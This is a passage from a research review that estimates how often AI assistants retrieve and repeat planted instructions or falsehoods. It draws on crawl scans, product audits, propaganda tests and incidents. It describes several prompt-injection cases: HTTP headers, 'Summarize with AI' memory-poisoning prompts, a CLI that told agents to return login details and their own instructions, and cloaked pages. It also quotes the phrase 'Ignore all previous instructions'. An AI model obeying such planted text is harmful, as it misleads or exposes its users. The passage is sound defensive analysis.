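The most useful exception is *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), which describes a scan by Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents. The scan covered the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, but almost all of these headers pointed to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Only 30 sites tried to give AI systems orders, and 22 of them did so as a prank. Signals Corps also read files called llms.txt, in which site owners describe their sites for AI systems, and found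 attempted attacks in the files of two of 113,457 sites.

Andrews also tested three Claude models in a coding tool. By default, the models detected the planted headers and did not act on them. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they acted on the headers in seven of nine runs. A harmless-sounding request from a user can therefore lead a model to follow planted instructions that it would not otherwise follow.

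In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported on planted instructions that the company's monitoring systems had detected. Orders to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6% of cases, attempts to destroy data 14.2%, and unauthorised payments 6.2%. The share aimed at destroying data is much higher than in Khodayari and Acharya's dataset, where it was about 1%. Unit 42 did not publish the number of pages examined or the number of cases, so these shares can't be turned into a rate. The report is inconsistent on attempts to fool content moderators, giving their share as 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

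Sewani's report for Forcepoint lists ten live pages that carry planted instructions, including some that ask for payments. Ten examples can't show how common such pages are. Sewani suspects that some page authors share tools, because the same wording turns up on unrelated sites, but people copying a joke from social media would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

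A company that sells web data reports in *Hidden prompts in HTML* that it found the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" on dozens of active sites. The number was stable until June 2024, jumped in July, and kept growing through 2025. That is few sites, but the growth fits Google's figures. Some of the growth could come from pages that only discuss the phrase.

### Ten pages drawn at random

Khodayari and Acharya's rate gives a rough idea of exposure if we imagine an assistant that answers each question from ten pages drawn at random from the crawl. The chance that at least one of them carries an instruction is

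1 − (1 − p)^10

where p is the share of pages with an instruction, 9,676 out of 1.2 billion. The result is about 8 in 100,000, or one question in 12,400.

If the assistant reads plain text and follows 3.9% of the instructions it encounters, the chance that it obeys one is about 3 in a million:

0.00008 × 0.039 ≈ 0.000003

It would be about 1 in a million with HTML or snapshots, where models followed 1.1% of the instructions, and about 6 in a million at the small models' rate of 8.0%.

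Most of those cases would be nuisances. About 11% of the pages in the combined dataset carried instructions meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, so the assistant would follow such an instruction for about one question in three million. A service that answered a billion questions this way would follow roughly 3,000 planted instructions, about 300 of them meant to manipulate a reputation.

By comparison, a quarter of the questions in QACC had conflicting answers among ten Google results. To turn up that often, planted instructions would have to be on nearly 3% of the pages an assistant fetches, about 3,500 times the share in the crawl. Undercounting alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the two figures measure different things, because QACC used real searches and the calculation above uses random pages.

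### Why the sum doesn't estimate real risk

AI assistants don't choose pages at random. A search engine may lower the risk of retrieving planted instructions by preferring popular sites, which have fewer of them, but an attacker can raise it by targeting a particular query.

Suppose a rival of Marlow's plants an instruction on one page and gets it into the top ten results for "Marlow's refund period". The number of such pages in the crawl would rise from 9,676 to 9,677, but for customers who ask that question, exposure would rise from 8 in 100,000 to nearly 100%.

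Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns in which attackers filled pages with keywords to rank higher in search results, in one case for people looking for a certain piece of software. Zscaler, which sells security products, tested 26 models on that site with an agent that could make payments, and four of them paid. That is a much higher rate than in Khodayari and Acharya's trials, though the two tests differed in many ways. The instruction was plausible in context because it presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error.

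The scans also miss many of the places where an attacker could plant text:

- Common Crawl has little from behind login pages, and Google notes that it lacks most social media.
- It contains no private email. Anyone can send a message to an assistant's user, and the message does not have to outrank other pages.
- A list of mostly English phrases will miss instructions in other languages, disguised spellings and new wordings.
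- Text inside pictures is invisible to a search of page code, although some agents work from screenshots.
- Some pages assemble their instructions with a script after loading, a trick that Unit 42 found on a scam advertisement.

A site can also show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. These sites could tell visitors apart, though they didn't necessarily change the page. An attacker could use the same method to show Common Crawl a clean page and a particular shopping assistant a hostile one. Khodayari and Acharya therefore describe their count as a lower bound on explicit, text-based instructions.

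Nobody knows how many planted instructions the scan missed. If it found only one in a hundred, the exposure rate for ten random pages would be about 0.8%, still well below the rate for conflicting answers. But that rate would not apply to customers who ask a question that an attacker has chosen, or to users whose assistants read their email.

### Planted falsehoods have no telltale phrase

All these scans look for text addressed to a machine. The rival's "returns guide" with a 7-day refund period contains no such text, so none of the published scans counts pages like it.

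Sewani suggests using context to separate real attacks from articles about them, such as whether the author hid the text and whether the text gives an order. Neither check helps with planted falsehoods, which can be in plain view and need not tell the reader to do anything. Even perfect fact-checking would not separate planted falsehoods from a blogger's honest mistakes.

Some pages are borderline cases. On one site, 540 pages contained instructions for AI systems to disregard their existing instructions and trust no other source, along with a claim that the page was the authoritative source on its subject. If the owner deleted the instruction to disregard existing instructions but kept the claim to authority, the scan might no longer find those pages, but an assistant could still repeat the claim.

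Businesses have a growing reason to make that change. As models get better at refusing instructions from web pages, a flattering article will probably earn a company more recommendations than a hidden instruction. The number of planted instructions could then fall while the amount of text written to mislead AI systems rises.

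## Audits of AI assistants in public use

An audit asks a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries, a set of questions and checks the replies. Audits come closest to what an ordinary person experiences because they include the live web, the company's search system and whatever model it is running that day. But the auditor usually sees only the answer and the links beside it, not the full retrieved text.

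Without access to an assistant's logs, an auditor will find it hard to tell what caused an error. Suppose an assistant replies that a shop's refund period is 60 days and links to the shop's returns page, which gives 30. The assistant may have fetched an old help page without citing it, misread the returns page, or answered from its training and added the link afterwards. Only the first of these is an error in retrieved text, and the auditor can't identify it without logs from the company that runs the assistant.

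Assistants can read more pages than they cite. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google says that its AI summaries sometimes draw on several pages and run extra searches in the background. An auditor can confidently attribute an assistant's error to retrieved text only if a cited page contains the same error or the wrong detail is distinctive enough to trace to a known source. Even then, the auditor may not be able to tell from the page why its author wrote the error.

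### Correct answers that their sources don't support

The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for the New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after it switched to Gemini 3.

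Over the same period, the ungrounded share of correct answers rose from 37% to 56%. Combining the two sets of figures gives a breakdown of all the answers:

| Answer | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the cited pages fully support it | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but ungrounded | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

The summaries became more accurate but harder to check. Perhaps Gemini 3 relied more on its own knowledge, or on pages that the summary didn't cite. In either case, an ungrounded answer doesn't show that the retrieved text was bad.

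A team at Washington University in St. Louis checked AI Overviews claim by claim and found that the cited pages failed to support about one claim in nine, NPR reports. A few of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. This rate is much lower than Oumi's 56%, but one unsupported claim is enough to make a whole answer ungrounded. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance of at least one such claim in an answer with seven would be

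1 − 0.89^7 ≈ 0.56

The exact match is a coincidence, since the two teams used different questions and methods, but it shows that both figures could be right.

The wrong answers that the Times published had several causes. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that reportedly gave conflicting dates. This looks like an accidental conflict that reached users, since it is hard to see why anyone would plant the wrong year. QACC found the same kind of conflict in Google results for a quarter of its questions.

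In two other cases, Google had found the right page. It linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but told the user there was no record of his induction. It found the right tourism site for a question about a river near Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. Better sources would not have prevented either error. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports a fourth case, in which Google gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date.

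Four examples picked by journalists can't show how common each cause is, but the citations give one rough limit. Google cited Facebook in 7% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones, so Facebook posts could have caused at most 7% of the wrong answers, unless the system also used posts that it didn't cite.

Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection matters more, because OpenAI built SimpleQA from tricky questions that at least one AI model had failed. The error rate for everyday searches is therefore probably lower than 9%. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. The improvement from 85% to 91% is more reliable than either figure, since both rounds used the same benchmark.

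These objections also apply to the large totals in some news reports. In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) applied the 9% rate to half of Google's 5 trillion searches a year and got 225 billion wrong summaries. This calculation assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

The test provides almost no evidence about planted text. An attacker gains little by planting a false date for a museum opening, so a set of trivia questions would miss most planted falsehoods even if they were common elsewhere.

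### Outdated news and rules

News questions are a better test of how assistants handle facts that change. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The replies date from May and June 2025, and most answered a shared set of 30 questions.

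The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of replies. About 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. Gemini raised the overall rate substantially. According to Search Engine Journal, 76% of its replies had a significant problem, compared with 37% or less for each of the other assistants.

The sourcing figure mostly reflects faults in the assistants. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists the kinds of sourcing error, including invented links, wrong claims about whether a source is available, and syndicated articles credited to the wrong publisher. An assistant can make any of these errors even when the page it retrieves is accurate.

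Retrieved text could have caused some of the accuracy problems, but the 20% includes both outdated facts and invented ones. In late May, several assistants still named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. They may have fetched old articles, which would be an error in retrieved text, or answered from training data collected before his death, which would be a failure to search.

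An earlier test by the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, separates the causes better. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of 200 news articles from excerpts. The test used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so the right page was easy to find. The tools still invented links, cited copies of articles, and often guessed when they should have declined to answer.

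Both tests date from 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. Assistants were already improving then. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, 51% of answers had a significant problem, and Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* gives the later figure as 37%. There seems to be no newer round of the international study.

For a more recent audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, which covered topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

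The faults that Full Fact found look accidental. Chatbots sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. A page on the rules in England could cause the second error without containing any false statements, much as Marlow's exchange rule could mislead someone who asked about refunds. The model could also have left out the distinction by itself.

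Asking every day also helps distinguish lasting errors from brief ones, which an audit that asks each question once can't do.

Full Fact's choice of questions probably explains much of the good result on misinformation. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) had asked several models about fake images and false claims already spreading online, and more than one repeated misinformation. Some did so even after Full Fact had published a correction. People who ask about viral claims are therefore at more risk than people who ask about ordinary civic rules.

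### Voting deadlines

An assistant can easily get voting rules wrong by accident. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that US voting deadlines and procedures vary by state, and sometimes by county, and change with each election. If an assistant relies on an accurate page for the wrong state or year, it can cause someone to miss a deadline.

The largest public test covered the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned researchers to put common voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took their prompts from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the prompts are closer to real searches than SimpleQA's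 questions are. NPR later covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics had an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

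The choice of product affected accuracy more than the question did. On voting logistics, about a third of Claude's answers had a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. These products could all search much the same web, so bad pages online can't fully explain the differences. How each product searches and uses what it finds must also matter.

The figure for Claude is disputed. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic said part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the two versions and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

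In one example, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The model could have taken them from a page about another election, or guessed. An attacker who wanted to keep people from voting might also plant a late deadline, but nothing in the published results suggests that this happened.

Other tests of election answers found very different error rates. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University in which answers about the time, place, manner and eligibility rules for voting were mostly about 92 to 95% accurate. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which error rates reached 48%. A guide needs many local facts, so it may offer more chances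 for error than one question about a deadline. These rates are useful for comparing products within one test, but not for estimating a general error rate for elections.

Relatively few people relied on such answers. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

Assistants in the midterm test cited about ten sources per answer. Local and regional news sites made up 17% of the citations, national news 10.8%, social media 6% and campaign websites 4.6%. When the researchers asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. A voter who asks about an accusation is therefore more likely to get an answer based on sources that promote one side.

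Those sources aren't necessarily planted. A campaign site openly tries to persuade people, though NPR reports that campaigns now write material for chatbots to repeat. Counting citations by type of website can't distinguish open persuasion from material written for chatbots, and it may also miss a site that pretends to be a local newspaper.

### Invented polls in real answers

The same answers contained one deliberate falsehood that researchers could trace. On 20 October 2026, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) describes a search for Wedgewood's figures in all the answers collected since July.

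The figures appeared in 869 of the 151,872 answers, or about 0.6%, and in 15 of the 63 races. All seven products repeated them. Copilot repeated them most often, in 298 answers, followed by ChatGPT with 258. Gemini repeated them in 13. Of 122 answers about races in Georgia, 34 presented the Wedgewood poll as the latest survey. The researchers found no doubts about the pollster in the answers they reviewed.

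Wedgewood's own website never appeared among the citations. Its numbers reached the assistants through sites that collect polls from many firms, including 270toWin, a source for 481 of the 869 answers, and Pollsmax, a source for 465. Once well-known sites copy a falsehood, assistants may repeat it even though none would have taken it from an unknown firm's website. A system that counted each site as an independent source would have given the number even more weight.

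Bad retrieved text probably caused the errors in these answers. The numbers were invented, so a model was very unlikely to guess them, and its earlier training could not have included any poll from that autumn. However, 72 of the answers cited none of the eight main poll websites that the researchers had identified, so it is less clear how the numbers reached those answers.

The polls were deliberate misinformation, but they probably count as natural under the definition used here. Wedgewood called its work a social experiment about the polling industry, so its targets seem to have been poll websites and their readers. An assistant that repeated the figures before 20 October made the same mistake as several experienced professionals who run those sites.

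Ordinary errors were more common than the invented polls. Clear factual errors appeared in 5.1% of answers in the October sample, about nine times the rate for Wedgewood's figures. The comparison is rough, because the two counts cover different periods and many of the questions had nothing to do with polls. Someone who asked who was ahead in one of the 15 affected races had a much higher chance than 0.6% of seeing an invented number.

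### Questions built on state propaganda

To test deliberate influence directly, NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They used 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In one of the latter, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

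In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also ran the questions through four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. NPR then judged each chatbot reply by three tests:

1. Did it begin with a correct answer, or challenge the false premise at once?
2. Did it analyse the claim or its sources accurately at any point?
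3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

A reply that passed all three counted as a debunk, one that failed all three as a complete failure, and anything in between as muddled.

The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of their replies. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that 12 of 180 replies (6.7%) were complete failures. Most of the replies that did not debunk the story were therefore muddled. In one, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story but had been impersonated in a video. Meta AI did note that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, which many readers might never reach.

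A page of search results counted as a failure if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, as happened on 18 of 120 pages (15%). Chatbots did better than search engines, but the difference is uncertain because the test used only 15 stories and including a Russian search engine may have raised the search engines' failure rate.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search links. They debunked most of the stories, but they failed completely more often than the search links did. Google's summaries usually got the answer right, while Bing's usually didn't. A good result for chatbots therefore may not hold for other products that write answers from search results.

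Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still had useful context and links. The first point is correct, and it is important because the 6.7% applies only after someone asks about a propaganda story. That makes the figure closer to an adoption rate than to the risk in daily use. If one question in 1,000 concerned such a story, complete failures would affect about 67 questions in a million. The true share of such questions is unknown and presumably rises during a war or an election.

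The test also can't show how much of the text was planted for AI systems. All 15 stories had spread on social media as well as on websites, so their writers clearly wanted human readers. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled Claude, or some stories may have had few other sources, leaving Claude with poor evidence and a higher chance of error.

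### The Pravda network

The same two explanations are central to a dispute over the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few readers. In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suggested they were meant for AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". If so, the articles are planted falsehoods in the strict sense.

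In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from a Russian network of sites that posed as American local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times". According to NewsGuard, 152 of 570 replies contained explicit disinformation, while 245 debunked the story and 144 declined to answer. In March 2025, it tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a different Russian network, Pravda, and reported that about 33% of replies repeated them.

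Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They argued that these citations came from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that an assistant can find almost nothing except Pravda pages.

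The two teams asked different questions, which probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard starts with claims it knows a network has spread. It asks about each one neutrally, then with a leading question, and finally as someone who wants help spreading the claim. The last kind of request is a poor guide to the experience of ordinary users, who are trying to find out what is true.

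*Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that by August 2025, chatbots had gained web search and no longer declined any of NewsGuard's questions. Search gave them current information, but they sometimes confused established news outlets with Russian imitations. Part of the added risk came from answering more questions, since an assistant that declines to answer can't repeat a planted page.

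Later work supports the idea that a shortage of good sources matters. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that certified fact-checkers had covered and 76% of those they had not, Abu-Fadel reports. The fact-checks don't necessarily explain the difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which reporters also cover. Wack also found that errors were more common when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce, so the amount of propaganda may matter too.

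The two explanations are compatible. Lawfare describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, and an attacker who looks for unanswered questions is deliberately using a data void. Suppose Marlow's opens a shop in Leeds and says nothing about returns there. If a rival publishes a false returns policy for the shop, the planted falsehood works because there are no other pages on the subject.

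The main disagreement is over what assistants would have answered without the network. AI companies could test this on their own products by asking the same questions again with the Pravda sites blocked from the search, but outside auditors generally can't. If the assistant then gave the right answer or answered "I don't know", the network would have caused the error. If it repeated the claim from another poor source, blocking the network would do little good.

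The evidence favours the data-void account of when ordinary users are at risk. Planted articles have the most influence on narrow topics with little reliable coverage, and few people ask about any one of these topics. This doesn't mean planting never works. Counting citations can't settle the question, because an assistant may cite a propaganda site to reject its claim, or repeat the claim without citing the site.

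### How often people open the sources

Users could catch some of these errors by checking the cited pages, but records of what people do suggest that they seldom check. Chandler cites Pew Research Center figures, published in July 2025, on visits to Google's results pages. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives figures on what people say they would do, taken from an Ipsos study of UK adults for the AOP, a publishers' association.

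| Situation | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google results with an AI summary | Observed | Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a link in the summary in 1% |
| Google results without an AI summary | Observed | Users clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits |
| Reply from ChatGPT | Stated | 26% of users say they would click at least one media link |
| Google results with an AI summary | Stated | 34% say they would click at least one media link |
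| Google's AI Mode | Stated | 37% say they would click at least one media link |

Pew's percentages are shares of visits, so they describe behaviour, although Chandler calls the research a survey. The gap between Pew's 1% and Ipsos's 34% is partly due to Pew counting single visits to a results page, most of which probably involved nothing worth checking, while Ipsos asked people about their intentions. People may also overstate how careful they are. The publishers behind the Ipsos study lose money when readers don't click, but that interest doesn't explain the gap, because the rates people reported to Ipsos are higher than those Pew observed.

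The summaries may not have caused the whole fall from 15% to 8%. Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others, and a person with a simple question may not need to click anyway. There seem to be no comparable public figures for observed behaviour with chatbots.

The links give little protection, as a rough calculation shows. If 10,000 people each see an AI summary and 9% of the summaries are wrong (the high rate from the SimpleQA test), 900 people get a wrong answer. If people open a link in the summary 1% of the time, whether or not the answer is wrong, nine of those 900 would look at a cited page. The number could be higher if people check more often when an answer seems odd or the decision is important.

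Opening the cited page also catches only some errors. It would reveal that Google had misread the tourism site for Goldsboro, but it would not help a customer whose assistant correctly reported Marlow's old 60-day page, or a voter who clicked through to a poll website and found Wedgewood's number there. Readers need a second source that doesn't copy the first to catch those errors, whether accidental or deliberate.

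In NPR's report, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, recommends an easier check, which is to ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He says the second answer is usually better. This is one expert's experience, though, and users who have no reason to doubt the first answer are unlikely to ask for a second.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from assistants despite these weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. In its tests, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. Those tests measured knowledge of political issues in general, so they can't show how many people would notice one wrong deadline.

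## Reported incidents involving misleading or planted text

In May 2024, Google's AI summaries advised people to put glue in their pizza sauce, and reporters traced the advice to an old joke on Reddit. Audits seldom trace errors to their source, but someone investigating an incident starts with a single bad answer or loss and can often find the page that led to it, and sometimes learn why the author wrote it.

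The glue advice was an accident. In six other cases, from 2025 and 2026, somebody planted the text, but only one, the spread of false customer-service numbers, has identified victims. The other five are either demonstrations or attempts with no confirmed loss.

### Glue in the pizza sauce

Soon after Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, one of them suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off (Fortune, 2024). The apparent source was a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

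Daily Dot points out that the comment was too old to have been an attempt to fool AI. By February 2024, though, some Reddit users were planning to fool AI with fake posts, after Reddit agreed to sell its content to Google for AI training. If one of them had posted the same joke for that purpose, it would have been a planted falsehood.

The system had found a useful Reddit thread but used the wrong part of it. According to Futurism, the thread's top comment gave the sensible answer that the pizza had too much sauce.

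Google's blog post *AI Overviews* attributes the glue advice to sarcastic or "troll-y" forum posts. Another summary answered "How many rocks should I eat?" from satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Google says practically nobody had asked this before and hardly any serious pages discuss it, which makes it a data void. In response, Google limited its use of satire and forum posts and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of question. In mid-June, Roytburg's *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (2024) listed glue as a persistent recommendation.

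Google's AI-generated advice to put glue in pizza seems to have harmed nobody. The only person named as having followed it is Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider journalist who made the pizza for a story, according to Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza*.

### A journalist's page about hot dogs

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain planted a falsehood to see whether AI systems would repeat it. He published a page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and claimed to be a champion himself. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he says the work took 20 minutes. By the next day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, though Claude did not. Futurism reports that some answers noted the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", which seemed to help.

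This is unusually good evidence of a planted falsehood, because Germain has explained why he wrote the page and nobody else had made the claim. The Pravda network's motives, by contrast, are still in dispute. However, Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for this subject. His page therefore had little competition, and few people could have encountered the false answer by chance.

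Businesses use the same method on questions that people actually ask. Harpreet Chatha, a search marketing consultant, told Germain that a company can publish a list of the best waterproof shoes, put its own brand first, and probably get ChatGPT and Google to cite it. As an example, Chatha showed him Google's AI results for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cites a study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. If that is right, self-serving lists reach users far more often than planted instructions do. But an assistant can cite a list without accepting its ranking, so the 44% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT repeated a company's claim to be the best. As with other marketing, it is also hard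 to tell which of these lists were written for AI systems.

Germain thinks these lists are more persuasive in an AI answer than in search results. A shopper who sees Marlow's at the top of a list of shoe shops on Marlow's own website can easily guess why. If an assistant repeats the ranking, it looks like independent advice unless she checks the link.

Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, though Google calls the change a clarification. The BBC's May 2026 follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back*, describes a search specialist who had just used the trick to make Google praise his sandcastles. It quotes Lily Ray, a search marketing researcher, who suspects that Google and ChatGPT have begun leaving companies out of answers if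 they seem to be promoting themselves.

### Instructions from ordinary companies

Germain's page contained a claim for assistants to repeat, but some companies plant instructions for them to follow. In February 2026, Microsoft described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it can affect answers weeks later, even to questions the company didn't predict.

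These instructions reach the model as part of the user's message rather than with a fetched web page, so they are not retrieved text in the strict sense. A model trained to ignore commands in fetched pages might still follow them, because they appear to come from its user.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 such prompts from 31 real companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools create the links, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get more citations in AI answers.

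Microsoft's report is good evidence that ordinary businesses are trying this method, but it doesn't show whether it works. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone made a worse decision. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. In several cases, the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.

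Instructions can also come from a service the user pays for. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its official command-line tool, which developers use to manage rented computers, had returned instructions to AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that one developer received a long block of English text instead of the usual reply to ordinary queries. The text contained instructions for his agent to send back the computer's login name, an email address, the location of the project's code, and the instructions the agent was following.

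Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no sign that any other agent did. He confirmed that the text came over a valid connection to the company's own servers, so a defence that trusts official sources would have let it through. He checked only one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company acknowledged sending such prompts.

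### False customer-service numbers

The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes what happened in 2025 when Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship. He searched Google for the cruise line's customer-service number and called the one he says the AI summary highlighted. The person who answered knew the prices and pickup points for the shuttles in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two false charges appeared on his card the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

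Criminals had presumably planted the number in the usual way, by posting it on review sites and message boards as a company's official phone number. Rivlin's recollection is the only evidence that he got it from an AI summary, but the Post's reporter found both Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney's. Google said it had acted on several of the examples. OpenAI said that many of the web pages ChatGPT had used seemed to be gone, and that its information could take time to update.

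A year later, Marcia Hannon wanted to change flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, reports that Hannon called a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines, then signed a form that appeared to come from the airline. The scammers tried to charge her card $4,500, but American Express blocked the payment. Couch-Friedman doesn't say whether Hannon saw the number in an AI summary or an ordinary result, so the case is better evidence that this fraud occurs than that AI contributes to it.

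The planting has become more elaborate. Couch-Friedman describes criminals who break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and add PDF files with false phone numbers, which the sites' administrators don't notice. The files benefit from the site's reputation. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that researchers found active campaigns against 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Some posts include emojis and unusual characters in the phone number to get past filters. Copies in web archives can keep supplying the number after a site deletes the original.

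The figure of 374 counts targeted brands, so it doesn't measure how many people received or called a false number. It fits other evidence that AI assistants repeat such numbers. In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that an assistant had given a scam call centre's number as the official line for Emirates. The assistant gave the same number when asked about booking with British Airways.

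This works only if the attacker can predict the question, which is easy because customers of every airline ask for its phone number. The fraud is older than AI answers. Ovide (2024) described it in ordinary Google results, and the director of fraud victim support at AARP, the American organisation for older people, calls customer-service scams "an everyday occurrence". Some people who call a false number from an AI summary would have found the same number further down the page. No figures seem to compare the two routes, so nobody knows how many victims AI answers have added.

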